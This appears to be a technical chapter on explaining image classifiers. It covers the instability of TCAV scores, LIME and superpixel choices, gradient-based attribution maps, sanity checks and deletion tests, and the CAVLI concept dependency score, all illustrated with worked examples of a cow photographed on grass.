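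TCAV did less well in a later caption experiment. *Cause and Effect* (2021) describes a network trained on data in which the caption "cat" was deliberately inconsistent with the class "dog". The sensitivity of "dog" to the "cat" caption should have been negative or at least mixed, but it was positive for every image tested, giving a TCAV score of 1. Replacing the linear concept classifier with a nonlinear one gave similar results. Perhaps the direction represented the presence of lettering more than the word "cat".

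### When more examples do not settle the score

More contrast images make a CAV more stable, but Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the TCAV score often fell at first and then levelled off. They attribute the levelling off to borderline images, whose sensitivity is close to zero. A tiny change in the CAV can switch such an image's sensitivity from positive to negative, which changes its contribution to the score from 1 to 0.

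For three texture concepts in one layer of ResNet-50, they fitted the variance of the score as 0.0396/N + 0.00134, where N is the number of contrast images. According to this fit, the standard deviation would never fall below about 0.037, however large N is. The floor was about 0.018 when they used the difference of means instead of logistic regression. Both floors are small, but they are averages over concepts, and the score for a concept with no real effect can vary much more.

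Schnoor and colleagues analyse that case by fixing one image and treating its estimated sensitivity as a random number. It follows a bell curve around the true sensitivity μ, with variance σ²/N, where N now counts all the examples behind the CAV. The chance that the estimate is positive is then

p = Φ(√N μ/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The image contributes 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the variance of its contribution is p(1 − p). The table shows what happens when σ = 1.

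| Examples (N) | Standard deviation of the sensitivity | Chance of a positive sign if μ = 0.1 | Chance of a positive sign if μ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 69% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 84% | 50% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 98% | 50% |

When μ = 0, the estimated sensitivity approaches zero as the number of examples grows, but it remains equally likely to be positive or negative. The variance of the contribution stays at 1/4, the largest possible for a number between 0 and 1. Few concepts have a true sensitivity of exactly zero, but a very small one causes the same problem in practice. With μ = 0.01, getting the sign right with 98% probability would take about 40,000 examples.

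Averaging over a class's images may not cancel these sign flips, because all the images share one CAV. If their gradients are similar, a slight turn of the CAV can change many signs at once. An auditor could then report that grass favours "cow" and, after drawing new examples, report the opposite.

Part of the variation comes from how the CAV is estimated. In *E-TCAV*, Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) found that the difference of means, which they call SignalCAV, gave less variable scores than SVMs did, and that these scores were more often significant. Using the difference of means gives less noisy sensitivities, but it can't stabilize their sign for a truly neutral concept.

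### Averaging several CAVs or smoothing one

The usual remedy is to average the scores of several CAVs, as Kim and colleagues already did. Schnoor and colleagues call this Multi-TCAV. It divides the N examples into s separate batches, builds a CAV from each, and averages the s resulting TCAV scores. For a neutral concept, this reduces the variance from 1/4 to 1/(4s).

However, splitting leaves each CAV with only N/s examples, which makes it noisier. With μ = 0.1, σ = 1 and 400 examples, a single CAV has a 98% chance of giving the correct sign. With four CAVs trained on 100 examples each, each has an 84% chance, so the average score drops towards 0.5. The variance of the score also rises, from 0.022 to 0.033. Splitting helps when the concept is close to neutral but can hurt when it is not.

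α-TCAV uses all the examples for one CAV and replaces the jump from 0 to 1 with a smooth curve. A sensitivity far above zero still contributes nearly 1 and one far below zero nearly 0, but a sensitivity close to zero contributes about 0.5. For a class, the score is the average over its images of

Φ(κ S(x)/τ(x)),

where τ(x) is the standard deviation that the sensitivity of image x would have if one redrew the examples, and κ sets how steep the curve is. A very large κ gives back the ordinary TCAV score. If the gradient is zero, the image contributes 0.5 rather than 0, which removes the ambiguity of a low score on a plateau.

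To estimate τ(x) for the difference of means, one takes the dot product of the image's gradient with each example's activation, then computes the variance of these products within the concept set and within the contrast set. The estimate is the square root of the sum of the two variances, each divided by the size of its set.

Schnoor and colleagues recommend two values of κ for different purposes:

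- **κ = 1/√(s − 1)** gives the same expected score as Multi-TCAV with s batches. Under their assumptions its variance is never higher, and for a neutral concept it is lower by a third with two batches and by about 36% with many.
- **κ = 1** makes each image's contribution the probability that its true sensitivity is positive, given the estimate and no prior preference for any value.

For the example with 400 examples, four batches and σ = 1, their formulas give the following averages and standard deviations for a single image.

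| Method | Neutral concept (μ = 0) | Weak positive effect (μ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV with one CAV | 0.50 ± 0.50 | 0.98 ± 0.15 |
| Multi-TCAV with four CAVs | 0.50 ± 0.25 | 0.84 ± 0.18 |
| α-TCAV, κ = 1/√3 | 0.50 ± 0.20 | 0.84 ± 0.13 |
| α-TCAV, κ = 1 | 0.50 ± 0.29 | 0.92 ± 0.13 |

Smoothing helps, but it does not eliminate the variation for a neutral concept. With κ = 1, an image's contribution for such a concept is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and more examples don't change this, because τ(x) shrinks along with the sensitivity. α-TCAV adds a measure of how certain the sign is, but it does not recover the strength of an effect. Dividing the cow logit by 100 divides both S(x) and τ(x) by 100, so the two classifiers with the five photographs would again get identical scores.

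Schnoor and colleagues tested the methods on bird photographs, using ten species, ten attributes and three networks. They used 40, 160 or 400 examples and redrew them 250 times in each setting, with five batches for Multi-TCAV. α-TCAV with the matching κ of 1/2 stayed close to the average of Multi-TCAV and had the lowest variance of the four methods, while ordinary TCAV had the highest. α-TCAV also ranked the concepts in almost the same order as the method it was meant to resemble, with rank correlations close to 1. An auditor who only wants to know which concepts have the highest scores therefore gains little from smoothing.

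The bird experiment also shows the limits of treating the scores as probabilities. The researchers compared each score with the sign from a reference CAV built on separate data. With κ = 1, the scores agreed best with a reference that pooled all the birds. But some attributes are more common in certain species, so the pooled direction partly represented species. When the reference instead compared birds of the same species with and without the attribute, the more cautious matching κ was generally more reliable. A probability of 0.95 that the sensitivity is positive refers to the direction that the examples define, whether or not that direction represents the concept well.

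Wenkmann and Garreau recommend training several CAVs on a modest number of images each, while Schnoor and colleagues recommend training a single CAV on all the images. Wenkmann and Garreau did not consider a smooth score, however. If the score counts signs, averaging over several CAVs is the safer choice for concepts that may be neutral. An auditor who can estimate τ(x) reliably has good reason to prefer α-TCAV.

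### The last layer

The flipping of signs is most extreme when only linear steps remain between the chosen layer and the logit. The logit is then

h(a) = w · a + b,

with fixed weights w and offset b. Its gradient is w for every activation, so every image has the sensitivity w · v. The TCAV score of a single CAV is therefore 1 if w · v is positive and 0 otherwise.

Suppose w = (2, −1) and the grass CAV is v = (0.6, 0.8). Then w · v = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and the score is 1. If a new sample of examples turns the CAV by 13 degrees to (0.4, 0.92), w · v becomes −0.12 and the score drops to 0. Neither score depends on the cow photographs, so photographs of trucks would give the class "cow" the same scores.

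Averaging over several CAVs can hide the problem. If 24 of 30 grass CAVs score 1 and the other six score 0, the average is 0.8. This means that four fifths of the CAVs gave a positive sign, but it looks as if four fifths of the cow photographs were sensitive to grass. The average contains no information about differences between photographs.

Aslam and colleagues note that this situation is common. ResNet, Inception and DenseNet, three widely used families of image classifiers, average the activations over all positions and then apply a linear layer to get the logits. Rahman and colleagues ran TCAV with the default settings of Captum, an open-source library, and 95.8% of the scores were exactly 0 or 1. A linear last layer produces such scores automatically, so an auditor who sees many of them should check which layer the software used.

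Because the gradient is constant, w · v can be computed with a single dot product and no images from the class. Aslam and colleagues propose it as a quick substitute for TCAV scores in the last five layers. They measured the agreement between two layers as 1 minus the average absolute difference between their scores. With the difference of means, agreement with the last layer before the logits mostly stayed above 0.75 for up to four layers further back. That may be enough for a first screening of many concepts, but an agreement of 0.75 means the scores still differ by 0.25 on average, which is as large as the gap between "no consistent effect" and a fairly high score.

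At this layer, reporting w · v is more informative than reporting only its sign. The logit is linear, so a step of any length ε along the CAV changes it by exactly ε(w · v). For the two grass CAVs above, the values 0.4 and −0.12 would show that the estimated effect is small and its sign uncertain, whereas the TCAV scores jump from 1 to 0.

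## Building a map of the pixels behind one prediction

An attribution map shows where in a photograph the evidence for "cow" lies, which a high TCAV score for grass does not. Some methods build the map by hiding parts of the photograph and recording how the output changes, while others compute it from gradients.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known hiding method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works on a model whose internals are out of reach:

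1. Divide the photograph into superpixels, small connected regions of similar colour.
2. Make many copies and hide a random subset of the superpixels in each.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its output for "cow".
4. Give more weight to copies that resemble the original.
5. Fit a surrogate model, a linear formula that predicts the output from which superpixels are visible.
6. Colour each superpixel by its coefficient in that formula.

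### Dividing the photograph

A common algorithm for the first step is simple linear iterative clustering (SLIC), which Achanta, Shaji and colleagues (2011) describe in *SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods*. The user chooses the approximate number of superpixels, k. For an image of N pixels, SLIC places k centres on a regular grid with spacing S = √(N/k), then moves each one slightly away from edges. For a 224 × 224 image with k = 49, S is 32 pixels.

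Each pixel then joins the nearest centre, where "near" combines colour and position:

D = √(d_c² + (d_s/S)² m²).

Here d_c is the difference in colour, d_s is the distance in pixels, and m sets how much position counts. Raising m makes the superpixels more compact and regular, but they follow the edges in the image less closely. SLIC searches only a window of 2S × 2S pixels around each centre, which keeps it fast. It then moves every centre to the average colour and position of its pixels and repeats the assignment, usually about ten times. Finally, it merges each stray fragment into a neighbouring superpixel.

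Take a pixel on a cow's brown ear, with S = 32 and the default m = 10. It lies 24 pixels from a centre on the head, with a colour difference of 5, so D is about 9. A centre in the green grass is only 8 pixels away, but the colour difference is 40 and D is about 40, so the pixel joins the head. If the grass is dry and brown, with a colour difference of 4, D for the grass centre falls to 4.7 and the pixel joins the grass. LIME then always hides that part of the ear and the grass together, so it cannot separate their contributions. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports similar problems with zebra stripes, image noise and partly covered objects, and lets the user draw regions by hand instead.

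### From masked copies to coefficients

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out the default settings of the LIME software. It makes 1,000 copies and keeps each superpixel with a probability of one half. A hidden superpixel gets its own average colour, unless the user picks another fill. If a share t of the superpixels is hidden, the copy's weight is

π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2ν²)), with ν = 0.25.

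The weight is 1 for the original image, 0.50 for a copy with half its superpixels hidden and 0.14 for one with three quarters hidden. The surrogate predicts the output as β₀ + Σ βⱼzⱼ, where zⱼ is 1 if superpixel j is visible and 0 if it is hidden. LIME fits the coefficients by minimising the weighted squared error plus a small penalty on large coefficients.

Researchers often change these settings. For example, *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses SLIC with up to 150 superpixels, 1,200 copies and a keep probability of 0.7.

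Suppose the cow photograph has only three regions, the head, the grass and the sky. Each can be hidden or visible, which gives eight combinations, so LIME can try them all.

| Visible, apart from the sky | Output, sky hidden | Output, sky visible | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Head | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Grass | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Head and grass | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

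With equal weights and no penalty, each coefficient is the average output with the region visible minus the average with it hidden. For the head this is 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.50, for the grass 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30, and for the sky 0.40 − 0.40 = 0.

The outputs follow the formula

0.05 + 0.40 × head + 0.20 × grass + 0.20 × head × grass.

The last term is an interaction that adds 0.20 only when both regions are visible. A linear surrogate cannot represent an interaction, so it splits the 0.20 equally between the two regions. The head adds 0.40 when the grass is hidden and 0.60 when it is visible, so its coefficient is the average, 0.50. The grass adds 0.20 when the head is hidden and 0.40 when it is visible, so its coefficient is 0.30. An auditor who expects the output to fall by 0.30 without the grass will be wrong, because hiding the grass in the full photograph lowers the output by 0.40.

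Weighting the copies by closeness, with the default weights, changes the coefficients to about 0.55, 0.35 and 0.00, which are nearer to the effects in the complete photograph. The weights have less effect in practice. With 60 superpixels, about nine in ten copies hide between 40% and 60% of them, and their weights lie between 0.34 and 0.67. LIME hardly ever draws a copy that closely resembles the original, so its "local" explanation mostly describes photographs with about half their superpixels hidden.

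Ribeiro and colleagues recommend reporting how well the surrogate fits. In the example, it explains 97% of the variation in the output (R² = 0.97). Real fits can be far worse. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) applied LIME to a ResNet-50 that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and forms. With SLIC superpixels, the average R² was only 0.22. Coefficients from such a fit describe a formula that misses most of the variation in the classifier's output.

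### Maps from gradients

Someone with access to the network can use gradients instead. The plain gradient map gives pixel i the value

∂F/∂xᵢ,

where F is the output for "cow", either the logit or the probability. One pass forward and one pass back through the network give the whole map. The weakness is saturation, as on the plateau of f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x): a pixel that helped to raise the output can have a gradient of zero.

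Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to fix this. The method starts from a baseline x′, an image that should contain no evidence, such as a black one. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the photograph x and averages the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

For the function above, with the baseline at 0 and the input at 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The integral is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives an attribution of 1. That equals f(2) − f(0), which illustrates completeness, the property that the attributions of all pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′). Software approximates the integral with a sum, and 20 to 300 steps usually bring it within 5%. The user can check the approximation by comparing the total attribution with F(x) − F(x′), and should add steps if the two are too far apart.

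Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the pixels. For example, the function min(x₁, x₂) rises from 0 to 1 between a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line between them, x₁ is always the smaller, so Integrated Gradients gives it the full attribution of 1. Raising the two numbers one at a time and averaging over both orders instead gives each 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective, but they favour the straight line because no other single path always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) explores other paths, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists variants that change the path, the baseline or both, for example by starting from a blurred copy of the image. Integrating over activations instead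 of pixels gives an estimate of a concept's share of a prediction.

A pixel that matches the baseline always gets zero attribution, because its attribution is multiplied by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. With a black baseline, the black patches of a black-and-white cow get no attribution, however much the classifier uses them.

Integrated Gradients and LIME can give the same attributions. Suppose the three regions of the cow photograph fade in together from black and the output follows the formula above at every brightness. The head's attribution is the integral of 0.40 + 0.20α as the brightness α goes from 0 to 1, which is 0.50. The grass gets 0.30 and the sky 0, so all three values match LIME's. On real networks the match is looser. Garreau and Mardaoui summed Integrated Gradients over LIME's superpixels and compared the five highest-ranked superpixels under each method. They measured overlap as the number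 of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer but 0.35 for InceptionV3, where the two methods typically shared two or three of the five. Choosing superpixels at random would give about 0.05.

Grad-CAM works on a late convolutional layer rather than on pixels. Such a layer consists of many feature maps, each a small grid of numbers that shows where in the image one learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first average the gradient of the class logit y over the Z grid positions of each feature map Aᵏ:

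αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.

They then add up the feature maps with these weights and replace negative totals with zero:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

Suppose three feature maps have the values (4, 0, 0), (0, 5, 1) and (0, 0, 3) at the head, grass and sky, and their weights are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.3. The weighted totals are 2.0, 1.0 and −0.7. The finished map replaces the negative total with 0, so the sky looks irrelevant even though it counted against "cow". Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because they want to locate the class, and negative regions probably belong to other classes. An auditor looking for shortcuts should keep the negative values, since they show which regions counted against the class.

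The map is also coarse. In VGG16 it has 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of a 224 × 224 photograph and can include both an ear and the grass behind it.

| Method | Work per photograph | Access needed | What the user must choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | About 1,000 forward passes | Outputs only | Superpixels, fill, number of copies, weights |
| Plain gradient | One forward and one backward pass | Gradients | Logit or probability |
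| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300 gradient computations | Gradients | Baseline, path, number of steps |
| Grad-CAM | One forward and a partial backward pass | Gradients and activations | Layer |

In an audit, judging these maps by whether they outline the labelled object can reward the wrong map. If a classifier uses the pasture, an accurate map will highlight grass and score badly. Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM this way, measuring how well it locates objects.

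### The fill colour

A hidden region still has to contain something, and the choice can decide the result. Garreau and Mardaoui show that if the classifier is a linear function of the pixels, with weight λᵤ for pixel u, LIME's coefficient for a superpixel is

Σ λᵤ × (original value − fill value),

summed over the pixels in it. Consider a patch of grass with three pixels whose greenness is 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and a classifier that adds 0.1 times the greenness of each pixel to its score for "cow".

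| Fill | Greenness of the fill | Coefficient for the grass |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0.21 |
| Grey | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| The patch's average colour | 0.7 | 0 |
| White | 1 | −0.09 |

The classifier relies on greenness in every case, but the coefficient is positive, zero or negative depending on the fill. LIME's default fill, the average colour, gives zero because it leaves the total greenness unchanged. An auditor who suspects that a colour matters should therefore avoid that default and, in any case, compare several fills.

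Maps made with different fills can agree and still be wrong. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) made eight maps for a photograph that InceptionV3 labels "band-aid", each with a different fill. The fills included black, the superpixel's average colour and the average colour of its neighbours. None of the eight maps ranked the plaster as the most important region. Even when a superpixel is filled with a flat colour, its outline can reveal what was there.

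### Copies unlike any real photograph

A photograph with half its regions painted over is unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier's output for it may reveal little about how it handles ordinary photographs. Lindl and colleagues compared 50,000 masked copies with 10,000 real photographs using the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the two sets' activations and is zero when their averages and spreads match. The distance was 30.5 with LIME's default fill, a flat colour, and 6.7 with LaMa, a recent inpainting model that fills the hidden regions with plausible content. With an older inpainting model it was 56.5, worse than with flat colour.

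LaMa also improved the explanations. It ranked the plaster first, and did better than standard LIME on a test of how confidently the classifier recognises a crop around the highlighted regions. But inpainting can restore what it is supposed to remove. In one photograph, LaMa redrew three rose hips from a few pixels left at the edge of the mask. Widening the mask by eight pixels removed them, and the classifier's confidence then dropped sharply.

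The danger is greater for grass. If a copy hides half the pasture and leaves the rest visible, the natural fill is more grass, so the coefficients could be close to zero even for a classifier that depends heavily on grass. Looking at a few dozen filled copies before trusting the map is a quick way to check for this.

### The number of superpixels and the random seed

Splitting an object across more superpixels reduces the credit each one gets. Garreau and Mardaoui analyse a detector that outputs 1 only when an entire shape is visible. If the shape lies in one superpixel, that superpixel's coefficient is 1. If it is spread over p superpixels, each gets about 1/2^(p−1) when the copies have nearly equal weights. Two superpixels would get 0.5 each, while five would get 0.06 each, or 0.31 in total. The coefficient halves even when only a sliver of the shape falls into a second superpixel. The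 superpixels of a finely divided head can therefore get lower coefficients than a patch of grass contained in one superpixel.

Superpixels can also hide a small cue by being too coarse. Telnoff and colleagues compared SLIC superpixels with boxes drawn around each piece of text, using a collection in which many documents carry printed identification codes that give away the document type. Earlier studies had found that classifiers exploit these codes. With text boxes, the code ranked as the most important region in 15 of 60 documents. With SLIC, it ranked among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. Someone using the SLIC maps would probably have missed that the classifier relied on the code.

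The random seed matters because LIME samples only a tiny fraction of the possible masks. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the coefficients converge as the number of masked copies grows, but their bound on the number needed rises with the seventh power of the number of superpixels. Telnoff and colleagues repeated LIME on the same documents with new masks and compared how the runs ranked the regions. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.43 with quickshift, the software's default segmentation algorithm, and 0.79 with SLIC. It was 0.93 with text boxes and 0.98 with a plain 4 × 4 grid. The grid did better partly because LIME had only 16 coefficients to estimate, and a stable map can still be too coarse to be useful.

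Two checks reveal a poorly sampled map. One is to rerun LIME with a new seed and compare the rankings. The other, from *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024), is to plot the classifier's output against the number of hidden superpixels. If the outputs fall in a narrow range, the surrogate has little variation to fit and the map will be poor.

### Randomising the weights

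A map that explains a classifier should change when the classifier does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and recomputed the maps at each stage. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

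Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradient values at each ReLU during the backward pass, failed because its maps stayed almost the same however many layers were random. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained classifier. Such a map of a cow would show a crisp outline of the animal even if the network had learned nothing about cows.

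In the Integrated Gradients maps, the outline of a bird remained visible after many layers were randomised, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled almost at once, and the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to about zero. The outline persists because the formula multiplies the averaged gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is itself a picture of the input. People who look only at the size of the attributions, which many displays emphasise, may mistake this outline for an explanation of the prediction.

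*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questions how much the test proves, arguing that the result depends on the images. If a picture contains a single object on an empty background, a trained and a random network may both produce a map of that object, because there is nothing else to highlight. The researchers instead used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, which is closer to the case of the cow and the grass. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the relevant object, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network.

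The choice of similarity measure also matters. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out one popular measure because earlier work found that similarity scores can stay high after randomisation when some structure from the input survives. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) gives an example from a medical image classifier with a built-in attribution map. After full randomisation, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was still 0.96, which on its own would suggest a failure, but the most important tenth of the patches overlapped by only 11%, about what chance would give. The overlap is more informative here because smooth maps without negative values tend to have a high cosine similarity whatever they highlight.

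The result can also depend on how much of the network is randomised. *FedXCrop* (2026) tested a crop disease classifier on 40 photographs of apple leaves. When only the final classification layer was randomised, the rank correlation with the original map was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of the image. When the whole network was randomised, the correlations fell to 0.18 and 0.26. The two methods would have looked similar if the test had included only full randomisation.

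If a method fails a well-designed randomisation check, that is good reason to discard it. Passing is only weak evidence in its favour, because a map of meaningless numbers would also pass if the numbers changed with the model's weights.

### Deletion and insertion tests

Deletion and insertion tests check whether the regions that a map ranks highly affect the classifier's output. A deletion test hides the regions from most to least important and plots the output after each step. If the ranking is good, the output falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. An insertion test starts with everything hidden and restores the regions in the same order, and a good ranking gives a large area.

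For the cow photograph, LIME ranks the head first, then the grass, then the sky. Deletion in this order gives outputs of 0.85, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.05, and insertion gives 0.05, 0.45, 0.85 and 0.85. If the three regions are the same size, the areas under the two curves are as follows.

| Order | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
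| Head, grass, sky | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Grass, head, sky | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Sky, grass, head | 0.58 | 0.25 | −0.33 |

The tests use only the order of the coefficients, so a map with coefficients of 0.50, 0.01 and 0 would score the same as LIME's, even though it would lead an auditor to dismiss the grass.

Deletion and insertion scores are also subject to the problems of masking. Sundararajan and colleagues warned early on that the output may drop merely because the network has never seen such an image. On the documents of Telnoff and colleagues, for example, Quickshift had a deletion area of 0.07, slightly better than SLIC's 0.09, but its insertion area was only 0.08, compared with 0.37 for SLIC and 0.76 for the text boxes. The classifier's confidence probably collapsed as soon as anything was masked, so almost any order of masking would have produced a small deletion area.

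Subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area reveals such cases. The difference is 0.01 for quickshift, 0.29 for SLIC and 0.73 for the text boxes. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, prefer this difference because rankings based on either area alone can change with the fill. They used it to compare over 300 combinations of segmentation, sampling and attribution formula on three networks and 1,000 photographs.

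The formula, which usually gives a method its name, mattered least. With several thousand random masks, LIME scored 25.8% and three rival formulas scored 24.0% to 25.6%. The number of masks mattered much more. With 49 regions, LIME scored 6.8% with 50 random masks and 24.1% with 400. A low score is expected with 50 masks, because the fit has 50 unknowns (49 coefficients and an offset) and no extra masks to average out errors. SLIC also beat a regular grid on these photographs but lost to text boxes on documents, so regions that follow the contents of the image seem to work best in both settings. An auditor with limited time should focus on the regions and the number of masks rather than the formula.

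### Colour, texture or pasture

Suppose a map passes all these checks and gives the grass a coefficient of 0.30. The classifier behind it could be responding to green, to the fine texture of the blades or to open pasture as a scene. If three classifiers, one of each kind, produced the same output for each of the eight masks, LIME would give them identical maps, and deletion and insertion tests would give them identical scores.

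Gradient maps use more information but discard much of it before the map is displayed. Grad-CAM adds up all the feature maps at each position, so a viewer cannot tell which learned pattern made a cell over the pasture bright. Sundararajan and colleagues combine the attributions for red, green and blue into one number per pixel. Displaying the three separately would still not show whether the classifier used the grass's colour or its texture, because both consist largely of differences in the green values.

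Properties that affect every pixel, like night-time, are even harder to show on such a map. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a rule that no pattern of visible and hidden superpixels can express. Finding out which property of the grass mattered requires changing one property at a time, for instance by turning the grass brown while leaving every blade in place.

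## Combining the two into a concept dependency score

An attribution map that gives the pasture a coefficient of 0.30 doesn't show which property of the pasture is responsible, and a CAV for grass doesn't show where the grass is in the photograph. *CAVLI* (Shukla, Bharati and Turk, 2023) combines TCAV with LIME to score how far a single prediction depends on a concept. The method assumes that if a decision depends on a concept, the regions that matter for the decision should also be the regions that the network associates with the concept. The paper's example is a classifier that detects buffalo on grassland. Shukla's 2025 thesis uses a cow on grassland instead.

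### The nine steps

1. Estimate the concept's CAV, v, at a chosen layer.
2. Divide the photograph x into superpixels with SLIC.
3. Make many copies of the photograph and hide a random subset of the superpixels in each.
4. Compute the conceptual sensitivity of every copy.
5. Fit a linear surrogate model that predicts this sensitivity from which superpixels are visible. Its coefficients, α, form the concept map.
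6. Run the classifier on every copy and record its output for the class.
7. Fit a second surrogate that predicts the output. Its coefficients, β, form the decision map.
8. Compute γ, the Pearson correlation between α and β.
9. Multiply γ by S(x), the conceptual sensitivity of the whole photograph.

The result is the concept dependency score:

CDS = γ × S(x).

Steps 2, 3, 6 and 7 are ordinary LIME. CAVLI adds the first surrogate, which treats the sensitivity to grass as if it were the classifier's output and divides it among the superpixels. Unlike LIME, CAVLI therefore needs a gradient from the network for every masked copy. An auditor can reuse these gradients for every concept at the same layer, because only the dot product with v changes.

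Shukla and colleagues multiply by S(x) to give relevant concepts higher scores. Correlation doesn't depend on the size of the coefficients, so a concept with almost no effect on the class could still have γ = 1. Multiplying by S(x) also protects the CDS from the sign flips that make TCAV scores unstable for neutral concepts, because the CDS shrinks along with the estimated sensitivity.

### Six superpixels

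Suppose SLIC divides the cow photograph into six superpixels. Two classifiers, A and B, have the same concept map for grass and the same sensitivity, S(x) = 0.4, but different decision maps.

| Superpixel | α for grass | β, model A | β, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Body | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Legs | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Grass, left | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Grass, right | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
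| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The correlation is

γ = Σ(αᵢ − ᾱ)(βᵢ − β̄) / √(Σ(αᵢ − ᾱ)² × Σ(βᵢ − β̄)²),

where ᾱ and β̄ are the averages over the superpixels, which are 0.15 in every column here. For model A, the numerator is −0.0175 and the denominator √(0.16 × 0.06) = 0.098, so γ is −0.18 and the CDS is −0.07. For model B, they are 0.1225 and 0.123, so γ is 0.99 and the CDS is 0.40.

The ranking is right, since B relies mostly on the pasture and A mostly on the animal, but A's score of −0.07 is misleading. The two grass superpixels supply 0.25 of A's total weight of 0.90, or 28%, and hiding both would lower A's output by 0.25 if the effects of the regions simply add up. The score makes grass look irrelevant to A's decision, or even like slight evidence against "cow", because the correlation compares each region with the average region, and A's grass is no more important than average.

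It can also be wrong in the other direction. Suppose model C has the decision map 0.135, 0.14, 0.145, 0.175, 0.17, 0.135, in the order of the table. Every region matters about equally, but the grass matters slightly more, and this small difference follows α exactly.

| Model | Grass's share of the decision weights | γ | CDS | Sum of α × β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28% | −0.18 | −0.07 | 0.12 |
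| B | 72% | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| C | 38% | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

C's score is as high as B's, although grass accounts for about half as much of C's decision. A CDS of 0.40 therefore does not mean that 40% of the evidence came from grass, and the sum of several concepts' scores has no meaning.

The last column multiplies the maps region by region instead of correlating them. This separates B from C and gives A a positive value. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) builds on this operation. It multiplies a concept map, which marks where the feature maps match the CAV, by a relevance map, which divides the class score among the positions of a layer. The product is large only where the concept is present and the classifier uses the region, and it doesn't depend on how important the other regions are. *ConEx* then sets the concept's region to zero and records the drop in the class probability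 as a fraction of the original probability. If hiding the grass lowers the probability from 0.85 to 0.45, the concept's weight is 0.47. This weight is easy to interpret, but the method still has the problem of choosing what to put in place of a hidden region.

### How noisy the correlation is

A correlation over six superpixels is computed from only six pairs of numbers, so it can be large by chance. For two unrelated maps with r superpixels, the correlation has a standard deviation of 1/√(r − 1), which is 0.45 with six superpixels and 0.14 with 50. Chance correlations are probably larger in real photographs, because neighbouring superpixels tend to have similar weights. Shukla and colleagues do not report how many superpixels or masked copies they used, so it is hard to judge how much of a single score is noise.

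The segmentation can change the sign of the CDS even when the classifier and the photograph stay the same. Suppose SLIC had merged the two patches of grass into one superpixel, and that the effects of the regions add up. The merged patch would have α = 0.75 and, in model A, β = 0.25. With the other four regions unchanged, γ would rise from −0.18 to 0.30 and the CDS from −0.07 to 0.12.

Both surrogates also use the same masked copies. If some of those copies disturb the network, they can distort α and β together and create a correlation between them. Fitting the two maps on separate sets of copies would remove this source of correlation. Repeating the procedure with several segmentations would show how stable the score is.

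### Signs and units

Someone might build the CAV with grass as the concept and sand as the contrast. Swapping the two sets reverses v. The coefficients in α, the correlation γ and every sensitivity, including S(x), then change sign. The CDS is the product of γ and S(x), so it stays the same. For model B, the score for grass is 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.40 and the score for sand is (−0.99) × (−0.4) = 0.40. According to the CDS, the classifier depends as much on sand as on grass, although a step towards sand lowers the cow score.

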